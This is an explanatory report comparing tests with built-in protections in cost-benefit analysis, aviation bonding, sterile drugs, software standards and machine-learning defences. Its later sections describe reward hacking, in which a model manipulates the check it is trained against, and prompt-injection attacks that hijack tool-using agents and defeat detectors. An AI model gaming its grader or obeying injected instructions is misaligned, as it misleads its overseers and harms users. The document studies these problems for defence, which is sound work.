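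### When a check is worth its cost

The comparison so far counts only faults, while a real decision also depends on what faults and precautions cost. Let $p$ be the probability of a fault, $L$ the loss from releasing a faulty system, and $H$ the cost of cancelling the release. Without a check, the developer chooses the cheaper option, with an expected loss of $\min(pL, H)$. With a check, each possible reading $r$ occurs with probability $P(r)$ and changes the probability of a fault to $p_r$. The developer can then choose again, so the value of the check is

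$$V=\min(pL,H)-\sum_r P(r)\,\min(p_rL,H)$$

If releasing has the lower expected loss whatever the reading, the sum equals $pL$, because the updated probabilities average out to $p$. If cancelling always has the lower expected loss, the sum equals $H$. In both cases the developer makes the same decision as without the check, so $V$ is zero. A check is worth running only if $V$ exceeds its cost, which requires that some possible reading would change the decision.

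This measure, the expected monetary benefit of the information, suits a risk-neutral decision maker. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two alternatives for people who are not risk-neutral: the expected increase in utility and the most they should pay for the information.

Suppose cancelling costs 1 million dollars and releasing a faulty system costs 10 million. Without a check, releasing has an expected loss of 0.5 million, so the developer releases. If the system passes the 60% check, the expected loss from releasing falls to 0.23 million. If it fails, the chance of a fault rises to 24% and the expected loss from releasing to 2.4 million, so the developer cancels. The expected loss with the check is 0.325 million, so the check is worth buying for anything less than 175,000 dollars.

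If a faulty release would cost 100 million, the expected loss after a pass is still 2.3 million, which is more than the cost of cancelling. The developer should therefore cancel whatever the result, so the check has no value. If a faulty release would cost only 3 million, the developer should release even after a fail. This check can affect the decision only when a faulty release would cost between about 4 and 44 times as much as cancelling.

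The design measure helps more when the harm is large. If the harm is 100 million, the measure cuts the expected loss from releasing to 0.86 million, so releasing makes sense if the measure costs less than 0.14 million. Adding an audit cuts the expected loss to 0.54 million, so releasing makes sense if the measure and the audit together cost less than 0.46 million. A better check could also reduce the loss enough to justify releasing. If it caught 95% of faults, the expected loss after a pass would be 0.29 million.

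A reading can be useful even if it doesn't affect the current release. Designers may learn from a failed test what to fix in the next version, and a company may monitor a product more closely after seeing a record of near misses. But a developer gains nothing from a test if they would release the product and act the same way afterwards whatever the result. Agreeing on the decision rule beforehand, as ILAC recommends, makes it easier to notice when a test would change nothing.

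### Picking the best reading

Developers often test several versions of a product and keep the one that scores best. The winning score is then too good on average, even if each reading is unbiased, because the winner probably had a lucky error. Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If the options are equally good and the errors are normal, the best reading is on average 0.85 standard deviations better than the truth with three options, and 1.54 with ten.

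Suppose a developer builds ten variants that all have a true value of 11, over the limit of 10, and tests each once with a standard uncertainty of $u = 2$. The lowest of the ten readings will average about 7.9, so the developer should expect a reading near 8 even though every variant is unsafe. Without a guard band, the chance that at least one variant passes is 97.5%. With a guard band of $2u$, each variant has a 0.6% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 6%.

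Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the bias is never negative. If higher readings are better, the chosen option's reading is at least as high as the truly best option's, while its true value is no higher. Its reading minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the truly best option. That difference averages zero for the truly best option, so it averages zero or more for the chosen one.

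The bias is largest when the options are equally good, because measurement error alone then decides which one wins. It shrinks as the options differ more, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the paper after a reader found an error in their simulation. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the winner's reading is 0.54 standard deviations too high, not 0.22. Errors shared by all the options also reduce the selection bias, because they don't affect which option wins, but they can still put the winner's reading on the wrong side of a safety limit.

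The same bias appears in machine learning when someone scores several models on one set of examples and reports the winner's score (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026, *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*). A simple remedy is to test the winner again on fresh examples and use only the new result. The bias returns if a developer keeps retesting until something passes.

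Another remedy is to adjust each reading towards what the tester expected beforehand, with larger adjustments for noisier tests. Smith and Winkler showed that choosing by these adjusted estimates removes the bias. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, mentions a similar Bayesian solution that its author published a year after theirs. Ben-Haim objects that the tester needs a source for the prior probabilities.

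### Training against a check

Training a model to score well on a check selects for high scores much more strongly than picking from ten finished variants does, because the training algorithm repeatedly changes the model in whatever direction raises the score. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

How much damage this does depends on the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the real goal and $\xi$ is the error. If both follow normal curves and are independent, then on average

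$$G=\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\xi^2}\,M$$

with $G$ and $M$ measured from their averages, and $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_\xi$ the standard deviations of the goal and the error. If the two standard deviations are equal, half of any improvement in the score is real. Pushing the score higher still helps, just less than it seems to.

Errors can be much more harmful when they have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. A moderately high score may well come from a good system, but an extremely high one is more likely to come from an enormous error. The 2024 paper finds that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top scores, the goal gets worse as the measure rises. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. The kind of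 effect stays the same with light tails, and for heavy-tailed error the paper gives an example where too much optimisation harms the goal.

These models describe the effects of selecting for high scores, but the systems under selection can also change the relationship between the score and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises four Goodhart mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant identified in 2018. In the mildest, "regressional" Goodhart, the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. "Extremal" Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system far outside the range in which the measure tracked the goal.

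Causal Goodhart occurs when the score and the goal are correlated, but raising the score does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a grader that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Training then produces longer answers that are no better. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the model manipulates the score. The paper's models were too weak to do this, and the paper warns that its results might not hold for models that could.

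A check can lose much of its value as evidence once a developer uses it in training, which is the reason to keep the chain of thought away from the grader. To keep a check informative, the developer has to leave it out of training and use it sparingly to choose between models.

Audits of design measures have the same weakness. If managers reward staff for completing checklists, staff may complete them but do little of the work they are meant to record. This is less likely to satisfy an auditor who inspects the product itself or arrives without warning.

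### What tips the choice

When the possible harm is large, a pass from an imprecise check may not lower the risk enough to justify a release. The decision also depends on whether the harm is reversible. A company that can recall a product and repair the damage can release it after a modest check and correct mistakes as they appear, but if the harm is permanent, those corrections come too late for the people already harmed.

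A design measure may be expensive or make the product worse. These drawbacks usually apply to every unit, including the 95% in the worked example that would have been sound anyway. A check also has drawbacks, mainly because it wrongly fails some sound systems.

Timing can favour either option. Testers can often check an existing product within days, while a redesign may take a year, during which people keep using the old version. In that case it makes sense to check now and redesign as well. But if the check comes at the end of development, testers may find a failure when the design is slow and expensive to change and the pressure to release is strongest.

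Average figures are misleading when there is an adversary. A check that catches 60% of ordinary faults may catch almost none of the faults that an adversary has chosen to get past it. An attacker will also look for the 8% of systems in which the design measure was misapplied. Removing the opportunity for attack altogether, for example by disconnecting a computer from the network, is better than making it less common. If that is impossible, checks that the adversary cannot predict work better than a fixed set.

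Finally, the choice also depends on whether anyone can verify that staff applied the design measure correctly. An interlock's wiring or a grader's code is usually easier to examine than a rare failure, but if correct application is as hard to observe as the failure, the developer still relies on an imprecise check.

### When a check is the better choice

A design measure can be effective and still cost too much. Suppose again that a faulty release costs 10 million dollars and cancelling costs 1 million. The expected loss is 0.325 million with the 60% check and 0.086 million with the unaudited design measure. If the measure costs over 239,000 dollars more than the check, the check is cheaper overall, even though it leaves more than twice the risk in the systems that pass.

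OIML gives an example in which a manufacturer chooses inspection over a design change. Its machine makes precision resistors, and about 10% of them fall outside the permitted range. The manufacturer could buy a more expensive machine with less variation, but after comparing costs it keeps the old one and inspects every resistor. Out of 100 resistors, the inspection accepts 83 good ones and 1 bad one, and rejects 9 bad ones and 7 good ones. The share of bad resistors among those sold falls from about 10% to about 1%. To get the same result by changing the machine, the manufacturer would have to reduce its variation by about a third. OIML notes that a better process and a better instrument both reduce wrong decisions, and that the choice between them depends on costs and benefits.

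The argument for checks is also strong when nobody knows whether a design rule works. In the worked comparison, the rule has to cut the risk from 5% to about 2% just to match an imprecise check. A plausible rule may achieve less than that or introduce a new fault, and if a regulator makes it compulsory, everyone bears the burden. Having the developer test systems built with and without the rule may be the only way to find out whether it works.

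Inspection works well for the resistors because the instrument is precise, with a standard uncertainty one-tenth of the width of the permitted range. If the uncertainty were half the width, and the supplier accepted every reading within the range, about 6% of the accepted resistors would still be bad. The supplier would also throw away more than a third of the good ones.

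## Engineering practice: joints, medicines and software that testing cannot clear

The resistor factory can rely on inspection because its instrument precisely measures the property that matters. Aircraft manufacturers have no such instrument for a glued joint. Drug companies cannot test a bottle of sterile fluid without opening it, and nobody can run flight software for long enough to see how rarely it fails. In all three fields, engineers rely heavily on controlling how they make the product, although this control sometimes fails too.

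### Why a weak bond looks sound

Manufacturers glue aircraft parts together because adhesive saves weight and avoids drilled holes, where stress concentrates and cracks can start. A glued joint can have two kinds of defect. In a disbond, the surfaces have separated over some area, or never touched. An ultrasonic scan can find this because sound reflects off the gap. In a weak bond, the adhesive touches both surfaces everywhere but sticks to them poorly, often because of contamination or poor surface preparation. A weak bond has no gap to reflect the sound, so its scan looks much like that of a good joint.

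Thomas Kruse, an Airbus engineer, said in CompositesWorld's *Certification of bonded composite primary structures*, a trade-press article from about 2014, that Airbus scanned every component and could find disbonds from manufacture, but that a weak bond was something "which we cannot find".

A load test may not reveal poor adhesion either. Moisture and temperature changes can degrade a poor bond over years, so a joint that will eventually fail may carry its full load when it leaves the factory. Sound and weak joints would then both pass, so a pass would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Engineers can measure a joint's strength directly by pulling it until it breaks, but they can't then use that joint.

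### Three ways to satisfy the old US rule

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, addressed this problem in a rule for small airplanes, 14 CFR 23.573(a)(5). It covered bonded joints whose failure would destroy the aircraft. The manufacturer had to show that each one could carry the limit load, which is the heaviest load that engineers expect in service, by one of three methods:

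- **Design features:** work out the largest disbond that the joint can have while still carrying the load, and add features that prevent anything larger.
- **Load tests:** apply the critical load to every such joint on every aircraft built.
- **Inspection:** establish a repeatable and reliable non-destructive method that ensures the strength of each joint.

The FAA's *AC 20-107B*, its 2009 guidance on composite aircraft, describes the weaknesses of all three options. Nobody had reliably demonstrated a way to inspect for weak bonds at production scale, so the inspection option was included for future technology. Load tests may miss bonds that weaken only with time and exposure. Design features protect against occasional weak spots, such as those caused by contamination or too little pressure, but the FAA did not intend them to protect against a bad bonding process used across a whole fleet.

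Manufacturing errors can also be random or systematic. A row of rivets can stop a disbond that starts in one bad patch. But if a factory uses the wrong surface treatment for a year, the adhesive will be weak on both sides of the rivets in every aircraft built that year. The FAA therefore requires a qualified bonding process with rigorous quality control, whichever method the manufacturer chooses. The factory must control room cleanliness, surface preparation, the time before assembly, clamping pressure, adhesive thickness and curing temperature, and train its technicians for the specific materials and equipment.

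Manufacturers of large composite aircraft chose a design feature, putting mechanical fasteners, which engineers call "chicken rivets", through the adhesive in joints. CompositesWorld reports that Kay Blohowiak, a Boeing engineer, and her co-authors reasoned that no inspection method had been able to quantify a joint's long-term strength and that load-testing every critical joint on every new aircraft would be prohibitively expensive, which left fasteners as the remaining option. Kruse described a rivet as a second load path, which lets the joint carry the limit load even if all the adhesive fails.

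Rivets add weight and each one needs a hole, which are some of the problems that adhesive was meant to solve. Kruse added that typical fasteners do not always stop a growing crack. Boeing and Airbus both wanted to use fewer fasteners, but their engineers disagreed about how to do so. Blohowiak's team emphasised process control, with instruments that check each surface before the adhesive goes on. One instrument measures how a drop of liquid sits on the surface, which indicates whether adhesive will stick to it. Kruse replied that even perfect process control would not satisfy the guidance, and that it does nothing about damage in service. He saw more promise in better design and inspection, combined with sensors that monitor the structure in flight.

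### What happened to the rule

The FAA has since replaced the rule in a complete rewrite of Part 23, the regulations for small airplanes, which it published in December 2016 and which took effect in August 2017. The current durability requirement, section 23.2240 in eCFR's *Structural Performance*, does not mention bonded joints. It requires the manufacturer to develop inspections or other procedures that prevent structural failures caused by foreseeable losses of strength, but does not specify which methods to use.

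Industry standards now contain the detail. The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2024) lists standards that a manufacturer can follow to comply, including one on structural durability. ASTM, which publishes that standard, says it covers the fatigue strength, damage tolerance and residual strength of composite and bonded structures. The FAA accepted a newer edition of the overall package, with changes, in a 2025 notice of the same title. A manufacturer can also propose another method for FAA approval.

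The regulation therefore no longer contains the three options, and AC 20-107B quotes wording that the FAA has withdrawn. The FAA states that it based the new requirements on the safety level of the old ones, except for loss of control and icing, where it raised the level.

Large aircraft come under different rules. *Recommendation Report to FAA Structural Bonding* (Fualdes, Davis and Chesmar, 2021), written for a working group of manufacturers and airlines, recommends better guidance rather than a new rule. It puts strict control of materials and processes first, backed by enough redundancy to carry the limit load until an inspector finds the damage. It also advises designers to avoid bonded details in parts that have no backup, because the smallest dangerous flaw there may be too small to control even with a strict process.

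The members agreed on how large a disbond the structure should survive, but not on whether airlines should have to look for one. Most considered scheduled inspections a practical safeguard. Two objected to paying for repeated inspections to find damage with no defined cause. Their objection is reasonable if process control makes large disbonds extremely rare, but the accident record shows that process control has often failed.

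### Seventy-three bond failures

Momm, Ilcewicz and colleagues (2021), in *Bond-Related Aircraft Accidents/Incidents*, collected 73 aircraft accidents and incidents to which a failed bond contributed. They worked mainly from official investigations and classified the causes of each failure, allowing more than one cause per event.

| Cause of the bond failure | Share of the 73 events |
|---|---|
| Production | 52% |
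| Maintenance | 36% |
| Design | 21% |
| Operation | 3% |
| Undetermined | 8% |

Production or maintenance contributed to 60 of the events (59 in the study's conclusions). In some cases staff did not follow the process, but in others the process itself was wrong. In 2004, a regional jet lost power during its approach because panels in both engines had come unstuck and blocked the compressors. The crew landed outside the airport, and three people were lightly injured. Two organisations, one in Britain and one in the United States, had installed the panels using the manufacturer's instructions, which investigators found contained editorial errors, misleading steps and inconsistent curing data. The safety analysis had assumed that such panels were unlikely to disable both engines at once, but the panels in both had been bonded using the same faulty instructions.

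A corrected process can also fail. Also in 2004, a rubber de-icing strip flew off a propeller, broke a cabin window and seriously injured a passenger. Maintenance staff had left out a bead of sealant that keeps moisture away from the adhesive, and the British regulator later found about 100 propellers with the same omission. Some months later, the same aircraft lost a strip from a different propeller, which staff had overhauled under the revised procedure. That strip had adhered poorly for a different reason, and investigators found that two manufacturers' manuals gave different curing cycles.

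Backup measures such as rivets and inspections did not reliably prevent badly made joints from failing. On an Aloha Airlines flight in 1988, about 5.5 metres of the upper fuselage tore away, and one person died. The joints had both adhesive and rivets, but workers had prepared the metal surfaces improperly, and the maintenance programme had not detected the disbonds and fatigue cracks that followed. In 2002, a fan blade broke off inside an engine on a Boeing 747. The engine's manufacturer had found a disbond about 12 mm across in the blade during production and had accepted it. The disbond grew to 22 mm in service. Airlines had to carry out three inspections of the blade, but these were designed to find other defects, and none detected the growth or the cracks that started from the disbond.

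A design measure can even create the defect. In a conference version of the survey, Momm and colleagues describe a Concorde that lost about 70% of one side of its lower rudder in 1998. Investigators concluded that fitting rivets after bonding had opened small disbonds, which grew unseen until the panel failed.

Testing did catch some failures. In 2010, about 2.1 metres of a small airplane's wing came unstuck on a test flight during a factory audit. The FAA pilot landed safely. Investigators traced the fault to excess moisture during manufacture, and the FAA grounded 13 airplanes.

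Momm and colleagues conclude that no added layer of protection can by itself make up for substandard bonding. The cases support this, but the study cannot show how well process control works, because it includes only joints that failed. In an industry that relies mainly on process control, most failures will be process failures even if the method works very well. The thoroughness of the investigations also varied, and two of the four authors worked for the FAA, whose guidance the study supports.

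### Sterile medicines

Drug manufacturers learned about the limits of final tests from two contamination incidents in the early 1970s. In 1970 and 1971, contaminated intravenous fluids from one American manufacturer caused hundreds of blood infections in hospitals across the United States. Investigators traced the bacteria to the bottle caps. The fault came from a change in the caps' design, a new type of liner. Fluid that was sterile when it left the factory could pick up bacteria when someone in the hospital opened the bottle, so a factory test of the fluid would have missed them.

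In 1972, several patients in Plymouth, England, died after receiving contaminated dextrose solution. An inquiry chaired by Cecil Clothier found that trapped air had kept bottles on the lower shelves of a steriliser too cool. A thermometer had indicated the problem, but staff thought the instrument was faulty. The bottles sampled for the sterility test came from higher shelves and passed.

Even a random sample would probably have been too small. A standard sterility test uses 20 units from a large batch. If 1% of the units are contaminated and the sample is random, the chance that all 20 are clean is

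$$0.99^{20}\approx 0.82$$

The test misses a batch with 1% contamination about 82% of the time, and one with 5% contamination 36% of the time. To reduce the chance of a miss to 5% for a batch with 1% contamination, the manufacturer would have to open and destroy 299 units. For contamination of one unit in a million, it would have to destroy about 3 million.

The US Food and Drug Administration states in its 2011 guidance on process validation that inspection and testing alone cannot adequately assure a medicine's quality. Manufacturers have to design or build quality into the product. They design a manufacturing process, show that it works at full scale, and keep monitoring it during production.

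Heat sterilisation shows how such evidence can support a much stronger claim than a test of 20 bottles. At a fixed temperature, heat kills a constant fraction of the surviving spores in each interval. If $N_0$ is the starting number and $D$ is the time needed to kill 90% of them, the average number of survivors after time $t$ is

$$N(t)=N_0\times10^{-t/D}$$

Suppose $D$ is two minutes and a bottle starts with 100 spores. After 16 minutes, the average number of survivors per bottle is $100\times10^{-8} = 10^{-6}$, so about one bottle in a million still contains a live spore.

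Nobody can check this figure by testing bottles. It comes from extending a curve, the method Butler and Finelli rejected for software. The extrapolation is more credible here because the manufacturer can observe most of the curve. It can place strips that each carry a million heat-resistant spores in the coldest part of the load and check whether any spores survive. If none do, it has observed about six tenfold reductions and has to extrapolate only two more.

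Some manufacturers can therefore release medicines on process data alone, a practice called parametric release. They check each load's records of time, temperature and other critical measures, and ship it without testing the finished bottles for sterility. If the records fall outside the required range, the manufacturer cannot release the load, even if it passes a sterility test. That rule would have mattered in Plymouth, where a misleading sample conflicted with a correct thermometer reading.

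The approach depends on a well-understood process. Many protein medicines would not survive the heat, so manufacturers sterilise the ingredients and containers separately and fill the containers in a clean room. To validate the filling, they run the line with nutrient broth instead of the medicine and look for bacterial growth. By the rule of three, 3,000 units without growth give an upper bound of 0.1% on the contamination rate, a thousand times higher than one in a million. Manufacturers still run the sterility test on these products, although it adds little unless contamination is widespread.

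### Cracks that inspectors can find in time

Inspection can support a strong safety claim when the defect is a slow-growing crack in metal. Such a crack may take thousands of flights of repeated loading to become dangerous. Engineers can estimate how fast it will grow and what length it can reach before the part can no longer carry the limit load. They then schedule several inspections between the time the crack becomes detectable and the time it reaches that length.

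Engineers also measure how well the inspection works. They give inspectors specimens with cracks of known sizes, without telling them where the cracks are, and plot the probability of detection against crack length. They often use the length at which they have 95% confidence that inspectors find at least 90% of cracks. Finding 29 out of 29 cracks of that length is enough for that confidence, because an inspector with a true detection rate below 90% would find all 29 less than 5% of the time ($0.9^{29}\approx0.047$).

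Suppose a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from that length to its critical size, and the airline inspects the part every 4,000 flights. Inspectors will have three chances to find it. If they miss 10% of such cracks each time, and the misses are independent, they will miss a crack all three times in one case in 1,000. The true figure could be lower, because the crack grows and becomes easier to see between inspections. If the airline inspected only every 12,000 flights, the chance of a miss would be one in ten. The extra inspections add a margin of time, much as a guard band adds a margin to the reading.

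Three inspections give less protection if the same problem, such as paint over the crack or poor access, can make all of them miss it. Inspectors may also do worse in a hangar at night than they did on the specimens. The growth calculation must also fit the damage actually present. In the Aloha accident, cracks had formed at many rivet holes along the same joint. Neighbouring cracks can join up, so each becomes dangerous at a much shorter length than a single crack would.

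A weak bond does not meet these conditions at the start. Inspectors have nothing to measure that reliably predicts its strength, so repeating the inspection does not help. If the bond becomes a disbond, inspectors may see the damage, but they still need to know how fast it grows and have enough chances to catch it.

### Removing the hazard

System safety engineering has a standard order of preference for dealing with hazards, which the US Department of Defense sets out in MIL-STD-882E (2012). Engineers should first try to remove the hazard through their choice of design or material. If they cannot, the next choice is to change the design to reduce the risk, followed by adding protective devices and then warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and personal protective equipment come last.

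For a factory saw, removing the hazard might mean buying material already cut to size. An interlocked guard is a protective device, an alarm that sounds when someone opens the guard is a warning device, and a notice telling workers to keep their hands away is an instruction. Measures near the top of the order depend less on someone acting correctly at the moment of danger. The Department of Defense advises against relying on signs, procedures and training alone when a hazard could cause the most severe kinds of harm.

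The standard leaves inspection out of this order and treats it as a separate step, in which engineers verify that the chosen measure works. This is sensible because the order is a default and doesn't show how well each measure performs. An interlock that workers have defeated can protect them less than good training does, and the German safety professionals' estimates suggest that defeated safeguards are common. The standard also allows engineers to consider cost, schedule and performance when they can't remove a hazard.

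Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, applied the idea of removing hazards to the chemical industry. In 1974, a cloud of leaking cyclohexane exploded at a plant in Flixborough, England, and killed 28 people. In a late-1970s lecture titled "What you don't have, can't leak", Kletz argued that companies should ask whether they needed so much of a dangerous material before adding alarms, valves and procedures around it.

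His approach, inherently safer design, has four main strategies: using less of a hazardous material, replacing it with a safer one, using it under milder conditions, and simplifying the plant so that people have fewer chances to make mistakes. A smaller tank limits the size of a leak even if nobody foresaw the cause. Its volume is also easy to check, whereas an alarm has to work on the day of the leak.

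But removing one hazard can create or increase another. A plant that stores a tenth as much of a chemical may need ten times as many deliveries, with more lorries on the road and more occasions to connect and disconnect hoses. This moves some of the risk from people near the tank to people near the road. The same problem occurred on a larger scale when manufacturers replaced toxic or flammable refrigerants such as ammonia with chlorofluorocarbons, which were much safer to have in a kitchen. Decades later, scientists discovered that these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer.

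No safety test of the refrigerators would have revealed the damage to the ozone layer, nor would an audit confirming that the factories had used the right chemical. Designers who replace a hazardous material therefore need to compare the whole system before and after the change, including any new hazards.

### Software standards

Aviation regulators look at how developers write and check software, because software has no material to replace and no temperature to record. The main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sets levels based on the harm a failure could cause, from A for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe to E for software with no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

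These objectives concern requirements, reviews, tests and records. Level A also sets a demanding standard for how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. If a program opens a valve only when the pressure is high and the pump is off, the tests must show that changing each condition alone can change the outcome. This catches conditions that have no effect because a programmer wrote them incorrectly.

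RTCA states in the standard that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and that safety analysts cannot use levels as they use measured failure rates for hardware. Compliance with level A therefore does not show that software meets the aircraft target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, argued that nobody can feasibly show a link between software standards and operational safety. Since testers cannot measure a rate of one failure in a billion hours, they cannot compare the failure rates of software written under different standards. Safety also depends on the skills and tools of the engineers and managers, so even a good record would not show what the standard contributed. McDermid described standards as an "unplanned experiment". Committees produce them through a social process, and companies interpret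 them differently, which may explain why published standards differ so much.

McDermid proposed evaluating standards by how much uncertainty they remove. Suppose a developer claims the software meets its safety requirements because it passed tests based on those requirements and on the paths through the code. One objection is that the program might still crash on an operation the tests did not trigger. A review or an automated analysis of the code could answer that objection, but then someone has to ask how competent the reviewer is or whether the analysis tool is sound.

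On this view, a higher level in a standard should remove more uncertainty than a lower one. McDermid suggested testing this first with expert reviews, then with experiments on students, and finally with company data. He speculated that some standards would fail, and named the European railway software standard EN 50128 as an example. The paper was a short proposal with no results. Even a successful experiment would show only that a standard gives experts better reasons for confidence, not that the software fails less often.

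DO-178C may be effective even though nobody has proved it. Airliners that depend on software have a very good safety record, which would be surprising if the standard let through many dangerous faults. But pilots, backup systems and careful maintenance also contribute to that record, and nobody has run a comparable fleet with software written without the standard.

The standard also takes the system's requirements largely as given. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a flight-control function could push the nose down repeatedly based on readings from a single sensor. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, investigators found that the software had done what Boeing designed it to do. The code would have passed further tests against its requirements. Leveson had this kind of accident in mind when she blamed unsafe requirements.

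McDermid separates uncertainty about whether the requirements are right from uncertainty about whether the software meets them. Reviews and code analysis can reduce the second kind, but developers also need to know how sensors behave in bad weather and what pilots do when several alarms sound at once. McDermid thinks only testing can check developers' understanding of the real world, including the people who operate the system.

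## Experiments that compare built-in protections with tested ones in machine learning

Machine learning researchers can run something close to a controlled experiment on a protection by applying it to one copy of a model and attacking both the protected and unprotected copies. Aircraft engineers cannot do this with fleets, but copying a model takes few resources, and a defence that fails in the laboratory harms nobody. The protections compared so far include some backed by a mathematical proof and others supported only by the failure of known attacks.

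### Altered images that fool classifiers

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures. An attacker can often make it give the wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

Researchers usually judged a defence by attacking it and reporting how often the classifier still gave the right label. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Their developers had argued, without proof, that the defences would withstand an attacker who knew everything about the classifier. Standard attacks rely on the gradient, a calculation of how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless or misleading, so the attacks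 failed to find adversarial examples that still existed.

Athalye and colleagues used attacks that allowed for this, and kept to the limits on pixel changes that each defence's developers had chosen. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to 9% or less for the six and to 55% for the other one. (Some of these figures leave out extra training that the developers had combined with the defence.)

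The original tests had a large systematic error, so running the same attacks on more pictures would not have helped. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of this error. One sign, which works much like a planted failure, is an attack that sometimes fails even when testers let it change the picture without limit. Such an attack should always succeed, so any failure shows that it is faulty. They warned that the signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the list cannot be conclusive, because some defences that cause the error do not show the signs.

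The other two defences did not depend on misleading gradients. Both used adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on altered pictures until it labels them correctly. The better one was 47% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. An undefended classifier labels 95% of the unaltered pictures correctly. Athalye and colleagues found nothing that invalidated its developers' claims about the better defence. Defences without a proof can therefore be sound, but the conference's reviewers had accepted seven unsound ones along with this one.

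### A guarantee for small changes

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) built classifiers that they could prove resist small changes to a picture. Their method adds random noise to many copies of the picture, runs an ordinary classifier on each, and returns the most common label. A small change to the original picture barely changes the collection of noisy copies, so if one label wins by a wide margin, no small change can overturn it.

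Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If $p_A$ is above one half, the winning label stays the same for every alteration smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share $p_A$ of the area lies. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the guaranteed radius $R$ is 0.64 for a label assigned to 90% of the copies and 1.16 for one assigned to 99%. The theorem holds for any underlying classifier.

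The program still has to estimate $p_A$ by counting labels, so each certificate depends on a test. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and allowed a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. The program generates the noise itself, from exactly the distribution in the theorem, so the usual doubts about whether trials are independent and resemble real use do not apply. But the number of trials limits the radius it can certify. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the program can certify a radius of about $3.8\sigma$, and a million copies would raise this only to about $4.3\sigma$.

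The table gives their results for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Radius | Correct label with a certificate for this radius | Correct label on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The figures come from 500 pictures, and each row uses the noise level that worked best for that radius, which adds a slight selection bias. Apart from the small chance of wrong certificates, no attack within the radius can push accuracy on those pictures below 49%. The 47% for adversarial training is an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it.

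These radii are small. A change of size 1 could alter 1,000 of a picture's roughly 50,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. Altering a 10-by-10-pixel patch by 100 levels in each colour is a change of size about 6.8. That is far larger than any radius in the table, so the guarantee no longer applies, even though a person would still recognise the object.

The noise also makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures, as the last column shows. Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds to compute. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the program gave no answer for 12% of pictures, and an attacker could raise that share. Later researchers extended the method to alterations of other shapes, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that others have proved negative results about it.

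### Hidden instructions that hijack an agent

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read a user's email or make payments. A web page or email may contain a stranger's instructions, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes this weakness, called prompt injection, to language models processing trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of text.

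One response is to train a detector that flags suspicious text, or to train the model to ignore instructions from the wrong source. Developers then test the defence on known attacks and report how many it stopped. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger testing overturned many of these reported rates. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a competing kind of defence, reports similar weaknesses on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. Defences that mark untrusted text, or train the model to rank its sources of instructions, either let attacks succeed about as often as they did against an unprotected agent or stopped the agent from working.

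Attackers can also try to get past a detector many times. If a detector misses 1% of attempts, independently of one another, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that depend on the model telling instructions from data. Nobody has proved this, but the record so far is consistent with it.

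*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which divides an agent's work between two models rather than trying to recognise attacks. For example, a user might ask an agent to find the plumber's latest invoice and pay it.

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, make the payment.
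2. A second model reads the invoice and extracts the two values. It has no access to tools, so it cannot act on any instructions in the invoice.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. Before every use of a tool, it checks those records against a security policy.

A hidden instruction in the invoice cannot add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the invoice. The instruction could still make the second model extract the wrong account number, so CaMeL also needs the policy, which might forbid payments to an account number that came from an untrusted document.

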